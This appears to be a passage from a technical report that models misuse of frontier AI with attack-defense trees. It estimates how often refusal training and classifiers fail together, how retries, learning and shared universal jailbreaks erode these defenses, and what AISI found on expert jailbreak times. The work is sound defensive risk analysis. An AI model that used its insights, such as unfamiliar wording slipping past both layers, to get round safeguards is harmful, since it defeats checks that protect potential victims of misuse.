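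They acknowledge that their rule may underestimate the risk when several moderately likely paths interact. They also rely on expert judgment for the likelihoods and suggest using data from attack tests instead.

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) began to collect such data in *ATAG*. They built a database of attacks on language models because they found no standard catalogue comparable to CVE. Its entries can include the exact model version and the attack's success rate. Their software uses the database to generate attack graphs, which show how an attacker could combine weaknesses across several cooperating agents. They tried it on a trip planner and an automatic e-mail responder. A success rate measured on the model being analysed is better evidence than the rating of an analogous software flaw, but it can become outdated when the developer changes the model.

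Other researchers use language models to do the analysis. In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) propose having a model draft lists of threats from diagrams of how data moves through an application. *ThreatForest* (2026) uses several agents to write attack trees. *GARAGE* (2026) evaluates attack graphs written by language models and gives no credit for any step after the first invalid one, because an attacker could never reach those later steps. It reports that open models often know the subject well but produce inconsistent attack paths. Such tools might help an analyst find missing branches in a misuse tree, although none was built for that purpose.

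### Why the hospital method doesn't fit misuse

The intruder in the hospital tree harms the operator's patients, and the malicious customer in the OpenClaw tree steals from other customers. But someone who misuses a frontier model is a customer who wants the model's help, and the victims may have no connection with the developer. These differences affect nearly every part of the scoring.

Most of the hospital tree's preconditions disappear when the attacker is a customer, who can send a prompt without hijacking anything. This customer most closely resembles the tree's malicious authorized user. The control for that user, limiting permissions by role, has a counterpart in the vetting that Anthropic requires for its less restricted model. But a clinician with limited permissions can still do ordinary work, whereas a developer often can't tell from a customer's role whether a request is harmful.

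The exploitability score would barely vary between jailbreaks. A customer with an ordinary account attacks over the network, has low privileges and needs nobody else to act, so only attack complexity could differ. Every jailbreak would therefore score either 2.84 or 1.62. Adding a second classifier would not change the score if the first had already raised the complexity to "high". By contrast, Timm and colleagues found that safeguards varied greatly by company and by type of risk.

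The impact formula fits even less well. It measures harm to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, but a model that helps someone make a weapon may leak no data and keep running normally. According to NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, the base score is 0 whenever the impact is 0, however easy the attack is. An analyst could count the failed safeguard as a loss of integrity, but then a jailbreak that produces a rude joke might score as high as one that produces instructions for a weapon.

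Van hamme and colleagues' advice to limit what the agent can do applies only partly to misuse. It could help if a misuser wanted the model to attack a computer network through tools that the developer controls. If the misuser wants written instructions, the answer itself is the harmful product, and an output classifier is the developer's last chance to stop it.

Researchers who do study misuse have used other methods. Clymer and colleagues build a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below a stated level. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assigns probabilities to the stages of a cyberattack. Timm and colleagues measure the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, and they give a statistical lower bound on that cost where their random search found none. An analyst could attach these dollar figures directly to an evasion step in an attack-defense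 tree if the attacker uses the same search method.

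## Can a tree represent safeguards that work only some of the time?

An attack-defense tree can represent a safeguard that sometimes fails if the analyst gives each action a probability of success instead of a cost. The calculation is simple, and existing algorithms can do it. But it normally assumes that safeguards fail independently, and the safeguards around an AI model probably don't.

### Probability as an attribute

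*Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) gives the following rules for combining probabilities, where p and q are the probabilities of a node's two children.

| Node | Probability |
|---|---|
| AND | p × q |
| OR | p + q − p × q |
| C(x, y), with probability p for x and q for y | p × (1 − q) |

Each node's value is the chance that its player achieves the node's goal, so a defense with the value 0.9 works nine times out of ten. In one example, an attacker wants to compromise a server, and every basic action, including the firewall defense, has an invented success probability of 0.4. An insider needs both a network connection and a colleague's password, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. An outsider's attack must succeed and the firewall must fail, which gives 0.4 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.24. Stealing the server succeeds with probability 0.4. The chance that at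 least one of the three works is 1 − 0.84 × 0.76 × 0.6, or about 0.62.

This rule for OR assumes that the attacker tries every route. A burglar who gets only one attempt would pick the route most likely to succeed, which here is stealing the server, and would succeed with probability 0.4. Copae and colleagues follow this second approach, taking the largest probability under an attacker's OR. The two rules can give very different answers for the same tree, so an analyst who reports a probability should state which rule was used.

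### Leaky safeguards in the running example

The tree for the hosted model needs no new nodes to represent safeguards that work only some of the time. Each evasion action gets a probability of success, which is the chance that a prohibited request gets past that safeguard. All the figures here are illustrative. "Evade refusal training", which earlier took the attacker 10 hours, now succeeds with probability 0.10, and "Evade the classifier" succeeds with probability 0.02.

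Evading account controls gets the probability 1. The attacker already has an account in this example, and a ban doesn't stop a first request.

The bottom-up algorithm of Copae and colleagues can then compute the Pareto front. The first number in each pair is still the developer's spending, but the second is now the attacker's chance of success, which the developer wants to keep low. The numbers in these steps are illustrative.

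1. Refusal training starts with the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0). Without it, every request gets through this layer, and with it none do. The attacker's chance of evading it changes the second pair to (1, 0.10).
2. The classifier becomes (0, 1), (3, 0.02) in the same way.
3. Account controls become (0, 1), (2, 1). The second pair costs more and achieves nothing, so the algorithm deletes it.
4. A request has to get past every layer, so the algorithm multiplies the probabilities. The result is (0, 1), (1, 0.10), (3, 0.02), (4, 0.002).

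A developer who spends 4 units on refusal training and the classifier therefore lets through one prohibited request in 500. Account controls are not on this front, although they were the best use of 2 units when the tree's metric was hours. They become useful again once attackers send more than one request.

Copae and colleagues' paper contains a misprint that matters to anyone programming this calculation. Its table of attributes lists two special values for each attribute, one for an obstacle that doesn't hinder the attacker and one for an obstacle that the attacker can't overcome. For probability, these should be 1 and 0 by the paper's own definition, but the table swaps them. With the printed values, a defense the developer hasn't bought would stop every attack, and one the developer has bought would stop none.

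Copae and colleagues leave "probabilistic failures" to future work. For now, an analyst can treat each safeguard failure as a lucky action by the attacker, as this report does.

Bobbio, Egidi and Terruggia, in *A methodology for qualitative/quantitative analysis of weighted attack trees*, instead add a leaf for the defense's failure and join it by an AND to the attack that the defense is meant to stop. The attack then goes through only if it succeeds and the defense fails. For the hosted model, this gives the same 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002.

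### What a probability leaves out

The front above covers only the hosted model. In the whole tree, the attacker can always use the weaker open model instead, so the probability at the root is 1 however much the developer spends. That value is correct, but it leaves out the time the open model takes, which is 40 hours in this illustration. The probability would be 1 whether the attacker got help immediately or had to work for a week.

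The analyst can keep both quantities. Aslanyan and Nielson's method finds the best combinations of cost and probability, and Bobbio and colleagues calculate how likely an attack is to succeed at each cost. Their example is an attacker who wants control of a Unix computer. The attacker needs a user's password, and then either has to read the file of passwords or exploit two software flaws. With invented costs and probabilities, and no defenses, they get these results:

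| Cost of the cheapest attack that works | Chance of this | Chance of success at this cost or less |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 70 | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| 240 | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| 290 | 4.8% | 11.8% |
| No attack works | 88.2% | – |

This is more informative than the single figure an ordinary attack tree would give, which is the cheapest attack's cost of 20, because that attack works only 1.5 percent of the time. But the table understates the attacker's costs, because it counts only the steps that succeed. An attacker who spends 10 trying to read the password file, fails, and then takes the route that costs 240 has spent 250.

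Probabilities also help show which safeguard to improve. Bobbio and colleagues use the Birnbaum measure, which is the attacker's overall chance of success if a given action is certain to succeed, minus that chance if the action is certain to fail. In the Unix example, reading the password file has the highest value, 0.63, although it has only a 5 percent chance of success. If the system's owner left that file readable by mistake, most of the remaining protection would disappear.

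In the running example, the Birnbaum measure is 0.10 for evading the classifier and 0.02 for evading refusal training (both illustrative). Cutting the classifier's failure rate by one percentage point, from 0.02 to 0.01, halves the attacker's overall chance of success from 0.002 to 0.001. Cutting refusal training's failure rate by the same amount, from 0.10 to 0.09, only lowers it to 0.0018. An error in measuring the classifier's failure rate therefore changes the result five times as much as an equal error in measuring refusal training's.

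### Two layers can let through anything from 0 to 2 percent

The figure of 0.002 depends on the assumption that the two safeguards fail independently. Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer warn in a footnote that the bottom-up method works for probabilities only if the tree contains no dependent actions.

Suppose the developer tests 1,000 prohibited requests. At the illustrative rates, 100 of them get past refusal training and 20 get past the classifier. These totals don't determine how many get past both. If the 20 requests that fool the classifier are all among the 100 that fool refusal training, 20 get through. If none of them are, nothing gets through. In general, if the two layers let requests through with probabilities p and q, the chance of passing both lies between these limits:

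```
max(0, p + q − 1)   ≤   chance of passing both   ≤   min(p, q)
```

The possible overlaps lead to different advice about what to buy. All the figures in this table are illustrative.

| Overlap between the failures | Requests that pass both, out of 1,000 | Pair for both safeguards | What refusal training adds to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (4, 0) | It stops everything the classifier misses |
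| As expected by chance | 2 | (4, 0.002) | It stops nine in ten of the requests the classifier misses |
| Complete | 20 | (4, 0.02) | Nothing |

If the overlap is complete, the two safeguards together work no better than the classifier alone but cost 4 units instead of 3, so the last pair is no longer on the front. This resembles the earlier case in which a single evasion step defeated both refusal training and the classifier, except that an overlap can also be partial.

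Without evidence about how the layers' failures overlap, a developer can guarantee only that the combined failure rate is no higher than that of the best single layer. Adding layers that are no better than the best one doesn't lower this limit. For five layers that each fail at a rate of 0.10, the combined rate is one in 100,000 if the failures are independent, but one in ten if all five layers fail on the same attempts.

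### Why layers fail together

Developers often train a model's refusals and its classifiers on the same data. In the system that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data for both the model and its classifiers. This is sensible, but neither will have been trained on a kind of jailbreak that nobody has reported. A developer may also build the classifier from the same base model as the model it protects, and then both may fail on the same unusual phrasing. If both follow the same written definition of a harmful request, a gap in that definition weakens both.

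Layers can fail together even if neither influences the other, because some requests are harder to recognize. The illustrative figures below divide requests by whether their wording is familiar. Within each group, the two layers fail independently.

| Wording | Share of requests | Passes refusal training | Passes the classifier | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
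| Unfamiliar | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.0605 |
| All requests | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0065 |

The layers' overall rates are still 0.10 and 0.02, but the chance of passing both is 0.0065, more than three times the 0.002 you get by multiplying the two rates. Nearly all the requests that get through have unfamiliar wording. An attacker who knows this will use only unfamiliar wording, and will then succeed 6 percent of the time.

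Two safeguards can also miss fewer of the same requests than chance would predict. For example, a developer could collect the requests that get past refusal training and train a classifier to catch them. That classifier might score only moderately well on a general test but still catch most of the requests that refusal training misses.

### Adding a Bayesian network

An analyst who knows how the failures depend on each other can include those dependencies in the calculation. Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer's *A Probabilistic Framework for Security Scenarios with Dependent Actions* combines an attack-defense tree with a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from one event to another if the first affects the probability of the second. Each event has a table of its probabilities, with one row for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it.

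In their example, an attacker tries to infect a computer by e-mailing a virus or handing out a USB stick. The virus must then run. The owner can install and run an anti-virus program, and the attacker can use a fake program to stop the real one from running. The owner installs the program with probability 0.6, and runs it with probability 0.9 if it is installed and 0 if it isn't. The chance that it is both installed and running is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

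The bottom-up method can't use these conditional probabilities. It takes one probability for each action, which would be 0.6 for installing the program and 0.54 for running it. Multiplying these gives 0.324, which greatly understates the protection because it treats installing and running the program as independent events.

To find the attacker's overall chance, Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer go through every combination x of actions that might happen:

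```
P  =  Σ_x  f(x) · p(x)
```

Here f is the structure function and p(x) is the probability of the combination x according to the network. The formula adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which the attacker wins.

With their figures, this gives an infection probability of about 0.292. The bottom-up method would give 0.303, which is close because two errors nearly cancel. The method handles the anti-virus program badly, but it also errs in the other direction because it leaves out that a virus is more likely to run once the attacker has delivered it. An analyst can't rely on such errors cancelling in other trees.

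The number of combinations doubles with each added action, so the sum soon becomes too long to calculate directly. Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer shorten it with a method called fusion, which handles one variable at a time, using only the parts of the formula that contain it. For the virus example, this cut the calculation time from 3.4 seconds to 0.03 seconds. How well fusion works on larger trees depends on how strongly the actions depend on one another, and is hard to predict.

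This method keeps the tree and the network separate, whereas earlier researchers turned the whole attack tree into a Bayesian network. The separation suits AI safeguards because a developer who retrains a classifier can update the probabilities without redrawing the tree. The network is also smaller, since it contains only basic actions, not the larger goals above them.

For the running example, the analyst would add one event to the network, "The wording is unfamiliar", with arrows to both evasion steps. This event isn't an action by either side, so it doesn't appear in the tree. The formula still works because the structure function doesn't depend on it. With the illustrative figures above, the sum is 0.0065.

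The probabilities in the virus example still mix chance with choice. The 0.6 is the chance that the owner decides to install the program, but a developer choosing safeguards wants to know what follows from each decision. The analyst therefore has to fix a defense set, calculate the attacker's chance of success, and repeat this for every other set, which is easy for three safeguards but slow for twenty. The tables also grow quickly, and someone has to fill in 32 rows for an event with five others pointing to it.

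### Detecting an attack and stopping it

A safeguard can fail to detect an attack, or it can detect the attack but respond badly. Attack countermeasure trees, which Roy, Kim and Trivedi introduced, model these two failures separately. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, attacks, detections and mitigations each have separate probabilities in these trees. *Attack Countermeasure Trees* (Roy, 2010) allows detection and mitigation at intermediate nodes as well as at the leaves.

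A defense of this kind works only if detection and mitigation both succeed. If the attack step would succeed with probability a, and detection and mitigation work independently with probabilities d and m, the attacker's chance is:

```
a × (1 − d × m)
```

This formula shows that a classifier's detection rate isn't enough to describe the protection it gives. Suppose a classifier flags 98 percent of prohibited requests. The developer could respond to a flag in several ways, with these illustrative results:

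| Response to a flagged request | Chance that the response works | Attacker's chance of usable help |
|---|---|---|
| Block it | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Pass it to a weaker model | 0.90 | 0.118 |
| Log it for staff to review | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The second row resembles Anthropic's arrangement for Claude Fable 5. If the weaker model gives usable help in only one flagged case in ten, the attacker's chance of success is almost six times as high as with a block. An analyst who enters 0.02 for the classifier in all three cases will get that chance wrong in two of them.

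In *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees*, Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga (2015) recalculated one of Roy, Kim and Trivedi's cases, an attack by a malicious insider. Countermeasures lowered the attacker's chance of success, but by less when mitigation could fail than when it always worked. Kumar and colleagues then gave each event a random duration and had mitigation start only after detection succeeded. Timing matters for a safeguard that relies on human review. If a reviewer reads the log the next morning, the attacker already has the answer, and the review can only affect later requests.

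Attack countermeasure trees also have a node that requires at least k of its n children, which is useful for modelling classifiers that vote. Suppose three classifiers each independently miss a prohibited request with an illustrative probability of 0.10. If any one of them can block a request, the attacker gets through with probability 0.001. If two must agree to block it, which a developer might prefer because it causes fewer false alarms, the probability rises to 0.028. An ordinary attack-defense tree can represent this rule only by listing the three pairs of classifiers, so each classifier appears twice and the bottom-up method gives the wrong answer.

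Attack countermeasure trees have drawbacks too. They can't show an attacker countering a defense, so the analyst would have to account for every evasion technique in the probability that detection fails. Giving detection and mitigation separate probabilities also doesn't make the layers independent, because two classifiers can still miss the same request.

### Where the probabilities come from

Hardly any of the probabilities in this literature are measurements. Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer gave every action in the server example the same value. Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer filled in their tables "on an intuitive basis" and treated estimation as a separate research topic. Bobbio and colleagues chose theirs arbitrarily, and Kumar and colleagues varied the attack probabilities from 0 to 1.

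An AI developer can measure how often its safeguards fail more easily than the owner of a safe can, because it can send thousands of prohibited requests to its own model and count how many get through. But the developer needs the classifier's failure rate on requests that refusal training has already let through, and a typical test of the classifier by itself doesn't measure that.

In Karne's experiment, the best classifier missed 44 percent of the requests that the model refused in one wording and answered in another. If refusal training lets through an illustrative 10 percent of requests and a classifier misses 44 percent of those, the attacker's chance of getting past both is 0.044, more than double the maximum of 0.02 in the running example. A developer with these results would have to conclude that its figure of 0.02 came from easier requests.

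Karne selected requests that the model handled inconsistently, so 44 percent is closer to what an attacker would face after finding a wording that the model answers. It isn't an estimate of how often classifiers miss harmful requests in general.

A single failure rate can also hide differences between subjects. For example, the early OpenAI model that SecureBio tested without biological classifiers rarely refused requests about evading screening. Refusal training may have the illustrative failure rate of 0.10 across all subjects but a rate close to 1 on a dangerous subject like that. The developer then has one working layer on that subject instead of two. An analyst can draw a separate tree for each type of harm, with its own probabilities, but each tree then needs its own tests.

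A safeguard's failure rate therefore applies only to one version of the safeguard, at one setting, tested on one collection of requests. Developers change the version when they retrain the safeguard, and they change the setting when customers complain about false alarms, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards. Attackers can also choose requests unlike those in the test. In the illustrative example with two kinds of wording, an attacker who switched entirely to unfamiliar wording would raise the failure rate from 0.0065 to 0.0605 without any change to the safeguards.

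### Measuring joint failure

The most direct solution is to test the layers together, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did. Their results can't provide a correction factor for other systems because the overlap depends on how each developer built its layers.

A developer can test every combination of layers in one pass through the test set. It sends each request to the model without classifiers, records whether the model answers, and runs the classifiers on the same request and answer. The results show which requests each layer misses and how far the misses overlap. For classifiers that inspect answers, this is the only sensible approach, because a refused request produces no harmful answer to inspect. This method doesn't work for attacks that adapt to the safeguards, because an attacker who faces a classifier will write different requests from one who doesn't.

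Showing that a failure rate is low also takes a large test. If no request gets through in n independent trials, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. In the running example, complete overlap would give an illustrative rate of 0.02, and ruling it out takes about 150 requests. Showing that the rate is below 0.002 takes about 1,500. These numbers apply only if the requests are independent samples of what attackers would send. Testing 1,500 rewordings of the same 50 questions may reveal little more than testing the 50 questions would.

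If the developer has measured only the separate rates, the analyst can calculate the front twice, once with multiplied probabilities and once with the upper limit. Any purchase that appears on both fronts is a fairly safe recommendation. In the running example, refusal training alone and the classifier alone appear on both. The combination appears only on the first, so the developer should measure the overlap before paying for both safeguards.

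## Can a tree represent an attacker who retries and learns?

An attacker whose request fails can reword it and try again in minutes, so the chance of success on a single attempt is a poor guide to the risk. In *Beyond 2014*, a survey of research on attack trees, Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019) point out that the usual methods of analysis ignore repeated attempts at the same action.

In the running example, a prohibited request gets past both refusal training and the classifier with an illustrative probability of 0.002. If every attempt has this chance, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

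```
1 − (1 − 0.002)^n
```

This gives an 18 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, 63 percent in 500 and 86 percent in 1,000 (all illustrative). Safeguards that stop 99.8 percent of prohibited requests are therefore more likely than not to let at least one through when someone sends 347.

### Copying the attempt

The simplest way to draw retries is to copy the attempt many times and put the copies under an OR. Whether this gives the right answer depends on how the analyst combines the copies. These are the illustrative results for 500 attempts:

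| How the analyst treats the copies | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The OR takes the largest probability | 0.002 |
| All the copies stand for the same event | 0.002 |
| Each copy is a separate, independent event | 0.63 |
| The analyst copies each evasion step separately | Nearly 1 |

Taking the largest probability, as Copae and colleagues do, changes nothing, because all 500 probabilities are equal. Treating the copies as clones, which count as a single act, also changes nothing. The third row is correct if the attempts are independent. Applying the rule p + q − p × q to all 500 copies gives the same result as the formula above.

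The last row shows an easy mistake, which is to copy each evasion step separately. In the hosted-model tree, each evasion step is attached to its own safeguard, so an analyst might put 500 copies of "Evade refusal training" in one place and 500 copies of "Evade the classifier" in another. The tree then counts the attack as a success even if one request gets past refusal training and a different request gets past the classifier. A single request has to get past both, so the analyst must copy the whole attempt.

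An OR also underestimates the attacker's time, because it counts only the quickest copy and leaves out the time spent on failed attempts. At an illustrative five minutes per attempt, the tree would show a total of five minutes, while the attacker would need almost 42 hours on average.

### Retries against several layers

The average number of attempts an attacker needs is 1 divided by the chance of success on each attempt. The figures in this table are illustrative.

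| Safeguards | Chance per attempt | Average attempts | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 0.10 | 10 | 50 minutes |
| Classifier | 0.02 | 50 | About 4 hours |
| Both | 0.002 | 500 | About 42 hours |

If every attempt starts from nothing, the averages for the two safeguards multiply, giving 10 × 50 = 500 attempts, or about 42 hours. The earlier calculation in hours instead added the times needed to evade refusal training and the classifier, which here would give 10 + 50 = 60 attempts, or five hours. Adding is right if an attacker who gets past one safeguard can reuse that success in later requests while working on the other. The difference between 5 and 42 illustrative hours matters because the open model takes 40, and the attacker will choose the quicker route. A developer can make progress harder to carry over by giving the same reply whichever safeguard stopped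 the request.

The formula for repeated attempts also assumes that each attempt is independent, but people often send variations on the same idea. In the illustrative example with two kinds of wording, requests passed both layers with probability 0.0005 if the wording was familiar and 0.0605 if it was unfamiliar. One request in ten was unfamiliar, so the average was 0.0065. If every customer chose between the two kinds at random on each attempt, in that same proportion, 96 percent of them would succeed within 500 attempts. If nine in ten customers always used familiar wording and the rest always used unfamiliar wording, only 30 percent would succeed. The safeguards' average failure rate on a first attempt is the same in both cases, so a developer who measures only that rate can't tell how well the safeguards will resist repeated attempts.

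### Learning from failure

Customers who notice that familiar wording never works may try something else. Suppose that after 100 failures an attacker has learned enough to raise the chance on each further attempt from an illustrative 0.002 to 0.02. The chance of success by attempt 200 is then:

```
1 − 0.998^100 × 0.98^100  =  0.89
```

Without learning, it would be 33 percent. A single probability can't reproduce this pattern, as the last column of the table shows. All the figures are illustrative.

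| Attempts | No learning | Learning after 100 failures | Fixed chance of 0.011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 18% | 67% |
| 200 | 33% | 89% | 89% |
| 300 | 45% | 99% | 96% |

A fixed chance of 0.011 per attempt gives the right answer at 200 attempts, but it greatly overstates the risk at 100. The chance on each attempt depends on what the attacker has already tried, but a leaf has only one value.

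In this simple case, an analyst can avoid the problem by drawing 200 numbered attempts and giving each of the first hundred a probability of 0.002 and each of the rest 0.02. This works because the chance of success depends only on how many attempts have failed. If it also depends on how they failed, the tree soon becomes too large. With two kinds of failure, a refusal by the model and a block by the classifier, an attacker could have any of more than a million histories before the twenty-first attempt, and each might lead to a different next step.

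Learning can also change which route the attacker takes. In the illustrative example, it cuts the average number of attempts on the hosted model from 500 to about 132, and the average time from 42 hours to 11. The open model takes 40 hours, so learning makes the hosted model the faster route.

Past records are a weak guide to whether a persistent attacker will succeed. Wideł and colleagues warn that analysts often use the frequency of past successes in place of a probability, which is about future events. A developer's logs may contain mostly short, clumsy attempts by people who soon gave up. The success rate in those logs would be close to the beginner's 0.002, so the developer would underestimate the few people who persist.

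### One attacker finds it, many use it

Attackers can also learn from each other. Once one attacker has found a universal jailbreak, which may take a lot of work, others can copy it with almost no effort. The attacker's cost in an attack-defense tree is the cost to one attacker who starts from the beginning, so the tree can't show that someone else has already done most of the work.

In the running example, refusal training and the classifier together raise the time needed to use the hosted model to an illustrative 42 hours. Suppose one attacker spends those 42 hours and finds a universal jailbreak. If others can get a copy in one hour and ask the model in 2, each of them needs only 3 hours. A hundred attackers would then need 42 + 99 × 3 = 339 hours in total, whereas the original tree would predict that they all use the open model at 40 hours each, for a total of 4,000 hours.

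A lone attacker has little reason to spend 42 hours on the hosted model when the open model takes 40, but someone who expects to sell copies or belongs to a group does. The tree therefore omits the person most likely to spend those 42 hours.

Sharing the jailbreak also changes which safeguards to choose. The next table compares the best sets of defenses before and after the jailbreak starts to circulate, again with illustrative figures.

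| Budget | Best set before | Attacker pays | Best set after | Attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal training | 12 | Refusal training | 3 |
| 2 | Account controls | 17 | Account controls | 17 |
| 3 | Classifier | 32 | Refusal training, account controls | 18 |
| 4 | Refusal training, classifier | 40 | Refusal training, account controls | 18 |

One copied input now defeats both refusal training and the classifier, so buying both gives no more protection than buying the cheaper one. Account controls remain useful because an attacker can't copy another person's identity check as easily as a piece of text. The "after" columns apply only until the developer patches the jailbreak.

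An analyst can calculate both fronts but can't tell from the tree which one applies. That depends on whether anyone has found a jailbreak yet and how widely it has spread.

### How long experts need

The best evidence about attackers who retry and learn comes from red-teamers, who attack a system with permission and adapt as they go. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. For requests about biological misuse, AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI noted that the time was rising only for certain models and kinds of request,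 and it had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

In a more recent case, from spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

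These numbers are closer to what an analyst needs for an attack-defense tree than a failure rate is, because they measure how long an adaptive attacker takes. But they describe experts, and a novice might take much longer or never succeed. They also describe whoever finds the jailbreak first, not the people who copy it. An analyst can't convert six hours into a chance of success per attempt, since the experts presumably got better as they worked. The figures also don't show whether safeguards improved between the two reports, because one concerns biology and the other cybersecurity.

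Expert hours may also be the wrong measure of an attacker's effort now. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program does the searching, the attacker mainly needs computing power and access to the model, and can run the search overnight.

Tests that use only known techniques can make a system look safer than it is. One layered pipeline stopped the standard attacks on a test of catastrophic misuse, but researchers beat it with an attack adapted to it. The two models that resisted the attacks in Timm and colleagues' tests may also be vulnerable to adapted attacks.

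Any figure for evasion time also becomes outdated as people find new methods. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* therefore proposes that developers keep measuring the risk after release.

### From infinite trees to loops

The infinite trees that Kordy and colleagues mentioned in 2012 could also represent goals that depend on themselves, such as getting keys that are locked inside the box they open.

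Retrying without limit is a simple infinite tree. The attacker either succeeds at once or fails and faces the same tree again. If x is the chance of eventual success and N is the average number of attempts, the illustrative figures give two short equations:

```
x  =  0.002 + 0.998 · x        so  x = 1
N  =  1 + 0.998 · N            so  N = 500
```

An attacker who never stops is certain to succeed, so the useful question is how long it takes. The equations also show that an analyst doesn't need to draw the infinite tree, because a loop back to the start describes it completely.

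An attacker who learns is harder to represent with a loop, because the situation after 100 failures differs from the situation at the start. The model must record what has changed, and computer scientists call this record a state. Several extensions of attack-defense trees add states, time or both.

### Curves instead of numbers

The smallest change to the tree is to replace each basic action's single probability with a curve showing the chance that the action has succeeded by each point in time. Wideł and colleagues describe such a method, developed by Arnold and colleagues for attack trees without defenses. An OR succeeds when its first child does, an AND succeeds when its last child does, and a sequential AND takes the sum of its children's times. If the tree has no sequential nodes, the result for any moment is the same as an ordinary bottom-up calculation with that moment's probabilities.

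An analyst who knows only the average time to success can use an exponential curve, which describes an attacker who keeps retrying without learning. With the illustrative average of just under 42 hours, the curve gives a 62 percent chance of success within 40 hours. The formula for repeated attempts gives the same result for 480 five-minute attempts, which take 40 hours.

For an attacker who learns, the analyst needs a curve that rises slowly for about the first eight hours and then steeply, but the tree doesn't grow. Developers could estimate the curve by timing many red-teamers. A single result, such as AISI's six hours, gives only one point on it. The main weakness is that the curves don't affect each other, so learning at one step can't speed up another. The calculation can also become large, because the internal description of a combined curve may grow exponentially unless the software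 compresses it.

### Timed automata

A timed automaton is a diagram of states with clocks that control when the system can move between them. In *Modelling Attack-defense Trees Using Timed Automata*, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2016) use the attack-defense tree to describe the attacker's goal and a separate profile to describe the attacker's behavior. The profile sets the probability that the attacker chooses each action next and how long the action takes. Each action succeeds or fails at random. The method calculates the attacker's chance of success and expected cost within a time limit.

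*Quantitative Evaluation of Attack Defense Trees using Stochastic Timed Automata* (Jensen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) extends the method so that an action costs more the longer it takes. In its example, an attacker wants to replace a radio identification tag in a shop, either by threatening the staff or by identifying and bribing someone. The paper estimates the chance that an attack succeeds in time by simulating many attacks and counting the successes.

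The state in this model records which defenses are in place and which attack actions have succeeded so far. A failed action leaves the state unchanged, and the attacker can try again. Wideł and colleagues note that the method implicitly allows unlimited retries and treats all basic actions as independent.

This design has two consequences for the hosted model. First, a success is permanent, so once the attacker has evaded refusal training, that step stays done while they work on the classifier. With the illustrative figures, the attacker therefore needs an average of at most 60 attempts, not 500. An analyst who thinks that each request must get past both layers should merge the two evasion steps into one action with a success probability of 0.002.

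Second, a failure doesn't change the model's state, so the attacker can retry but can't learn from failing. The analyst can partly fix this by adding a basic action such as "Find a better approach", which makes a second, more promising version of the attempt available. The state then records the discovery, but the analyst has to decide in advance what the attacker can discover.

The number of states doubles with each added attack action or defense. The first hosted-model tree has five attack actions and three defenses, which gives 2^5 × 2^3 = 256 states. A tree with twenty of each would have about a trillion. Simulation avoids listing them all, but its estimates have some statistical error.

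Jensen and colleagues have the defender choose all defenses once, before the attack begins. They consider this more realistic than a defender who responds during an attack. That may be true for a shop, but the assumption doesn't suit a hosted model, because the developer can ban a customer between attempts.

### Stochastic games

In *Quantitative Verification and Synthesis of Attack-Defence Scenarios*, Aslanyan, Nielson and Parker (2016) translate the tree into a stochastic game so that both attacker and defender can react. Each player chooses moves, which succeed or fail by chance. This adds chance and costs to the simpler win-or-lose games that Kordy and colleagues had shown to be equivalent to trees.

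Sequential nodes divide the tree into phases. In each phase, the defender moves first, and the attacker sees the defender's choice before moving. Both players learn whether the phase succeeded before the next one starts, so a strategy can include a rule such as "continue only if the first step worked". A program then searches for the best strategies.

Their small example adapts Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer's virus attack by e-mail or USB stick, and lets the owner restore the system's settings as well as use an anti-virus program. The attacker's chance of success is at most 2.3 percent, based on invented probabilities. The attacker's best strategy is to try both delivery methods and run the virus only if it has arrived and survived. An attacker who paid for every action in advance would spend 150. Stopping after a failure reduces the expected cost to about 110 against an owner who uses both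 defenses, without changing the chance of success.

Aslanyan and colleagues also modelled a thief who breaks into a warehouse to remove the radio tags from its goods. The tree has twelve basic actions in three phases, and the game has 1,072 states and 2,052 transitions between them. The thief's best chance of success is 41 percent, which the ordinary bottom-up rules can also find without the game if both sides carry out every action. The game is useful for weighing the chance of success against the expected cost when players react to events. For example, it shows that some strategy succeeds at least 10 percent of the time with an expected cost of no more than 150.

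The game has no loops, and Jensen and colleagues point out that the attacker can't retry a failed action. An analyst could write each retry as a new phase and join it to the previous one with a sequential OR, which means the attacker tries the second option after the first fails. Each phase can have its own probability, so this would represent the attacker who improves after 100 failures. But Aslanyan and colleagues copy the next phase for every way the earlier phases could have ended, and merge the copies only when a sequential AND joins all the phases. The twenty-first attempt would need more than a million copies. A construction that stopped at the first success would avoid most of this growth.

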